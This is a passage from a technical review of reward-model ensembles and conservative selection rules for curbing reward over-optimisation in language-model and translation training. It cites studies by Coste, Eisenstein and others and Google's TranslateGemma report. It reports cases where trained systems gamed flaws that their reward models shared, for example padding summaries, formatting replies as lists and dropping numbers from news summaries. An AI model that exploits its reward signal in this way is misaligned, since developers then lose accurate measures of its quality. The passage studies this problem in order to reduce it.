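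A developer can't get the same protection by picking the best of the five models in advance. In the runs with clean labels, the model with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not over-optimise, while others with lower errors did. An ensemble of four models was noticeably better than one of three, but adding a fifth helped little.

In the sample answers, the ensembles reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, the system trained on a single reward model named the right one and then repeated that it was "a major hub" until it ran out of space. The system trained with the variance penalty repeated itself much less, but it placed the airport "about 70 miles east" of the city, when Seattle–Tacoma is about 14 miles south. The proxies were small networks that probably could not check a distance, so a wrong one would not have made their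 scores diverge.

### Errors that every model shares

In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the gold model that judged the results also supplied the labels, so apart from random noise the labels contained no mistakes for the proxies to learn. Human preference data may well contain such mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies in a conversation, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward came from a model that judges whether one text follows from another.

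They also pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Each of the five had a different random seed, so each was also trained on a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned every network five times on the human labels, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each ensemble consisted of either five models with different pretraining or five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning. Coste and colleagues used ensembles of the second kind.

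A reward model trained on pairs learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to both would not change its training loss. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the other models did, the ensemble's minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

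The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones matched the human choice between Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining also scored each other's choices too highly, so they shared some errors.

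The two kinds of ensemble differed accordingly. With best-of-$n$ on Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to the starting system's in the following share of cases:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning only | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same human labels as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's faults. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those labels. Like the larger model, PaLM 2 rated the ensembles above single models for summaries and replies, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger model's did.

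These results support the conservative rules less strongly than Coste and colleagues' results do. The minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is similar to the variance penalty, helped slightly with smaller models on Reddit posts. Hahami and colleagues point out that the minimum discards every score except the lowest, which does more harm when the ensemble is small or its errors are correlated.

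Reinforcement learning still exploited faults that all five models had in common, even with different pretraining:

- **Helpful replies:** about half of the trained system's answers were lists. In the human preference data, about 8% were, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected answers.
- **Reddit summaries:** length doubled, and so did the amount of text copied from the post. Human raters had favoured both only slightly.
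- **News summaries:** they became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that gives no figures cannot contradict the article's figures.

Ensembles improved the news summaries only a little, probably because every reward model could be satisfied in the same simple way.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the agreement to how networks extrapolate. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but far from the training data they may all continue the same trend. If preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, five networks can all learn that longer is better and then overrate a summary twice as long as any they trained on. An ensemble of translation metrics trained on the same WMT ratings could likewise all give a high score to text in the wrong language.

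Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement cannot reveal an error of this kind. Write each model's error as $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $u_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. If these parts are independent, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u),$$

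where disagreement is the variance of the scores that $R_{\text{var}}$ penalises. The shared error $c$ has dropped out of it. Two invented ensembles of five show how misleading this can be:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first ensemble disagrees a tenth as much as the second, but its error has five times the variance.

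No way of combining the models' scores can reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose all five models score a padded summary 2 points above a plain one. The scores would be the same whether the padded summary is 2 points better or every model overrates it by 2 points. Only an outside measure, such as a human rating, can distinguish the two cases. However, noise in the outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab remove this noise by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. Two closely related translation metrics would not meet that condition.

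### Cautious selection with one reward model

A developer can also be conservative without an ensemble, by limiting how strongly a single score influences the choice. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* first explains why drawing more candidates can hurt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting system's ordinary outputs, with rewards between 0 and 1. For a large enough $N$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best of $N$ falls short of a target level of quality by at most

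$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The coverage $C$ measures how rarely the starting system produces the desired outputs. If the target is a particular translation that the system writes once in 50 attempts, $C$ is 50. The first term reflects the risk that no candidate is good, and the second reflects the risk that some candidate is badly overrated. Quadrupling $N$ cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. The formula is an upper limit, so quality need not fall in practice, but the team also construct cases in which it does.

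Their alternative does not always take the top candidate. It aims to produce each output $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(x,y) - \tau}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting system and $\hat{r}$ the reward model's score. The threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. A program draws $N$ outputs to estimate $\tau$, then goes through samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. For four equally likely outputs with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the rule gives these probabilities:

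| β | Threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |

The protection comes from a cap on the weight of any one output. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight cannot exceed 11. A flawed output that the system writes once in 1,000 attempts can therefore make up at most 1.1% of the selected outputs, even if the reward model gives it a perfect score. Best-of-1,000 would select it 63% of the time. A KL penalty of the same strength offers much less protection because its weights grow exponentially with the reward. An output with a reward of 1 would get $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of one with a reward of 0.

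With the best choice of $\beta$ and enough samples, the shortfall is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and no method can guarantee a better rate in general. In some cases, the shortfall for best-of-$N$ is at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the best $N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a small $C$, again ignoring constants, that is roughly 0.046 for best-of-$N$, compared with 0.01. For a fixed $\beta$, drawing more samples never weakens the guarantee, although actual quality may still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

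The guarantee assumes that rewards have a known range, that the reward model is accurate on average over the system's own outputs for the given prompt, and that good outputs are not too rare. The best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer seldom knows. But the rule does not depend on disagreement between reward models, so it also limits errors that every member of an ensemble would share, if those errors are rare in the starting system's output. It gives little protection against common errors, such as penalising wrong dates too lightly when the system often gets dates wrong.

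The team compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples per problem from the small language model Phi-3-Mini. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-$N$ lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-$N$ raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule by 12.4%, a difference too small to show which was better. There were few significant differences on two other sets of questions. The team chose the best $\beta$ for the pessimistic rule but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-$N$, which also favoured the pessimistic rule. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-$N$ unusually well. The pessimistic rule might help more with translation, where quality has many grades, but the experiments did not test this.

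### TranslateGemma's five rewards

The most direct test of an ensemble reward in translation comes from Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). TranslateGemma is a version of the open language model Gemma 3 for translation, with 4, 12 or 27 billion parameters. Google first fine-tuned it on translation pairs and then used reinforcement learning with five rewards:

| Reward | What it scores | Scaling |
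|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, without reference | the whole translation | reversed, so that higher is better |
| AutoMQM, without reference | error spans, with standard MQM weights | none stated |
| chrF | character overlap with a reference | doubled |
| Naturalness judge | phrases that a native speaker would not write | none stated |
| General reward model | reasoning, following instructions, languages | none stated |

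AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark parts of the text, so they supply token-level rewards like those Ramos and colleagues derived from xCOMET. Google added the training signals and standardised the total over each batch. It reports no weights beyond the scalings in the table. Google doubled chrF so that its scale would roughly match the others. However, Ichihara and colleagues showed that the reward that varies most has the most influence on such a sum, and Google does not report how much each one varied.

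This combination works like the mean and does not penalise disagreement between the rewards. The five rewards measure more varied things than the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, but they are not independent. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge both build on Gemma 3, the same model family as the system being trained. chrF is also linked to MetricX, because its references were synthetic translations that Google made by sampling 128 versions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and using MetricX-24 to choose among them. If MetricX overrated a certain style, chrF would reward that style too.

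Professional translators marked errors under MQM in ten language pairs. The table gives the average penalties, so lower is better, and starts with the pair in which the largest TranslateGemma improved most on Gemma 3:

| Language pair | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Change | TranslateGemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
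| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

The largest TranslateGemma made fewer or less serious errors than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, did about as well in the two pairs into German, and did worse in Japanese–English. Google attributes that decline to mistranslated names and reports that other kinds of error became less common. MetricX or AutoMQM may penalise wrong names too lightly, as COMET did, though Google did not test this.

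The metrics showed larger gains than the human evaluation. On a separate test set, MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs, and the largest model's average penalty fell by 24%, from 4.04 to 3.09. The human penalty, averaged over the ten pairs above, fell by 9%. For English–German, the MetricX penalty fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators saw no improvement.

The metric scores and the translators' ratings differ more for the 12-billion-parameter version. MetricX and COMET-22 both scored it above Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and Google concludes from those scores that the smaller model surpasses the larger one. The translators gave the smaller model a lower penalty in only two of the ten language pairs and a higher one in seven. The two evaluations used different texts and languages, which may account for part of the difference. But MetricX was one of the rewards and was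 also used to select the synthetic training data, and COMET-22 was, like MetricX, trained on WMT ratings, so the metric scores are probably somewhat inflated.

Google did not publish a version trained on a single reward, nor human ratings from before reinforcement learning. The ten-pair evaluation therefore shows that the training method as a whole mostly worked for the largest model, but not how much combining rewards contributed. *Translation with Thought* compares single and combined quality rewards. With a COMET-type score as the only quality reward, BLEU fell rapidly during training. With COMET and BLEU combined, both rose in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The rise in BLEU is weak evidence of better translation because BLEU was part of the reward, but the combination did prevent the earlier decline.

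### Computing time and good outputs lost

An ensemble of five equal-sized models requires training all five and running each one on every output. In the study by Coste and colleagues, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 GPU. Pretraining each model separately takes the most compute, and Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained networks for others to use.

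Some designs reduce computation by sharing most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one network and reached gold scores similar to those of three full models, with one pass through the training data instead of three. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which small sets of added weights, one set per model, resisted reward hacking better than separate output layers. Other researchers average the parameters of several reward models into one, which needs only one scoring call but leaves no disagreement to measure. All these methods rely on a shared pretrained network, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models with the same pretraining share more errors.

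Conservative rules also reject good outputs. Suppose each of five models independently underrates a good translation 5% of the time. The minimum of their scores will then be too low $1 - 0.95^5$, or 22.6%, of the time. But if each model independently overrates a bad translation 5% of the time, all five will overrate it only about three times in 10 million. If the models' errors are strongly correlated, the minimum rejects fewer good translations but also far fewer bad ones. The good translations it rejects are probably the less conventional ones, such as an English equivalent for a German joke, because the models' training data contains few like them.

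*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) would lower the reward further, both where the models disagree and where human annotators gave varying ratings. The discount for human disagreement could catch cases where all the models have learned the same average of conflicting opinions. In translation, however, annotators disagree so often about where the errors are that this discount might also lower the reward for many acceptable translations.
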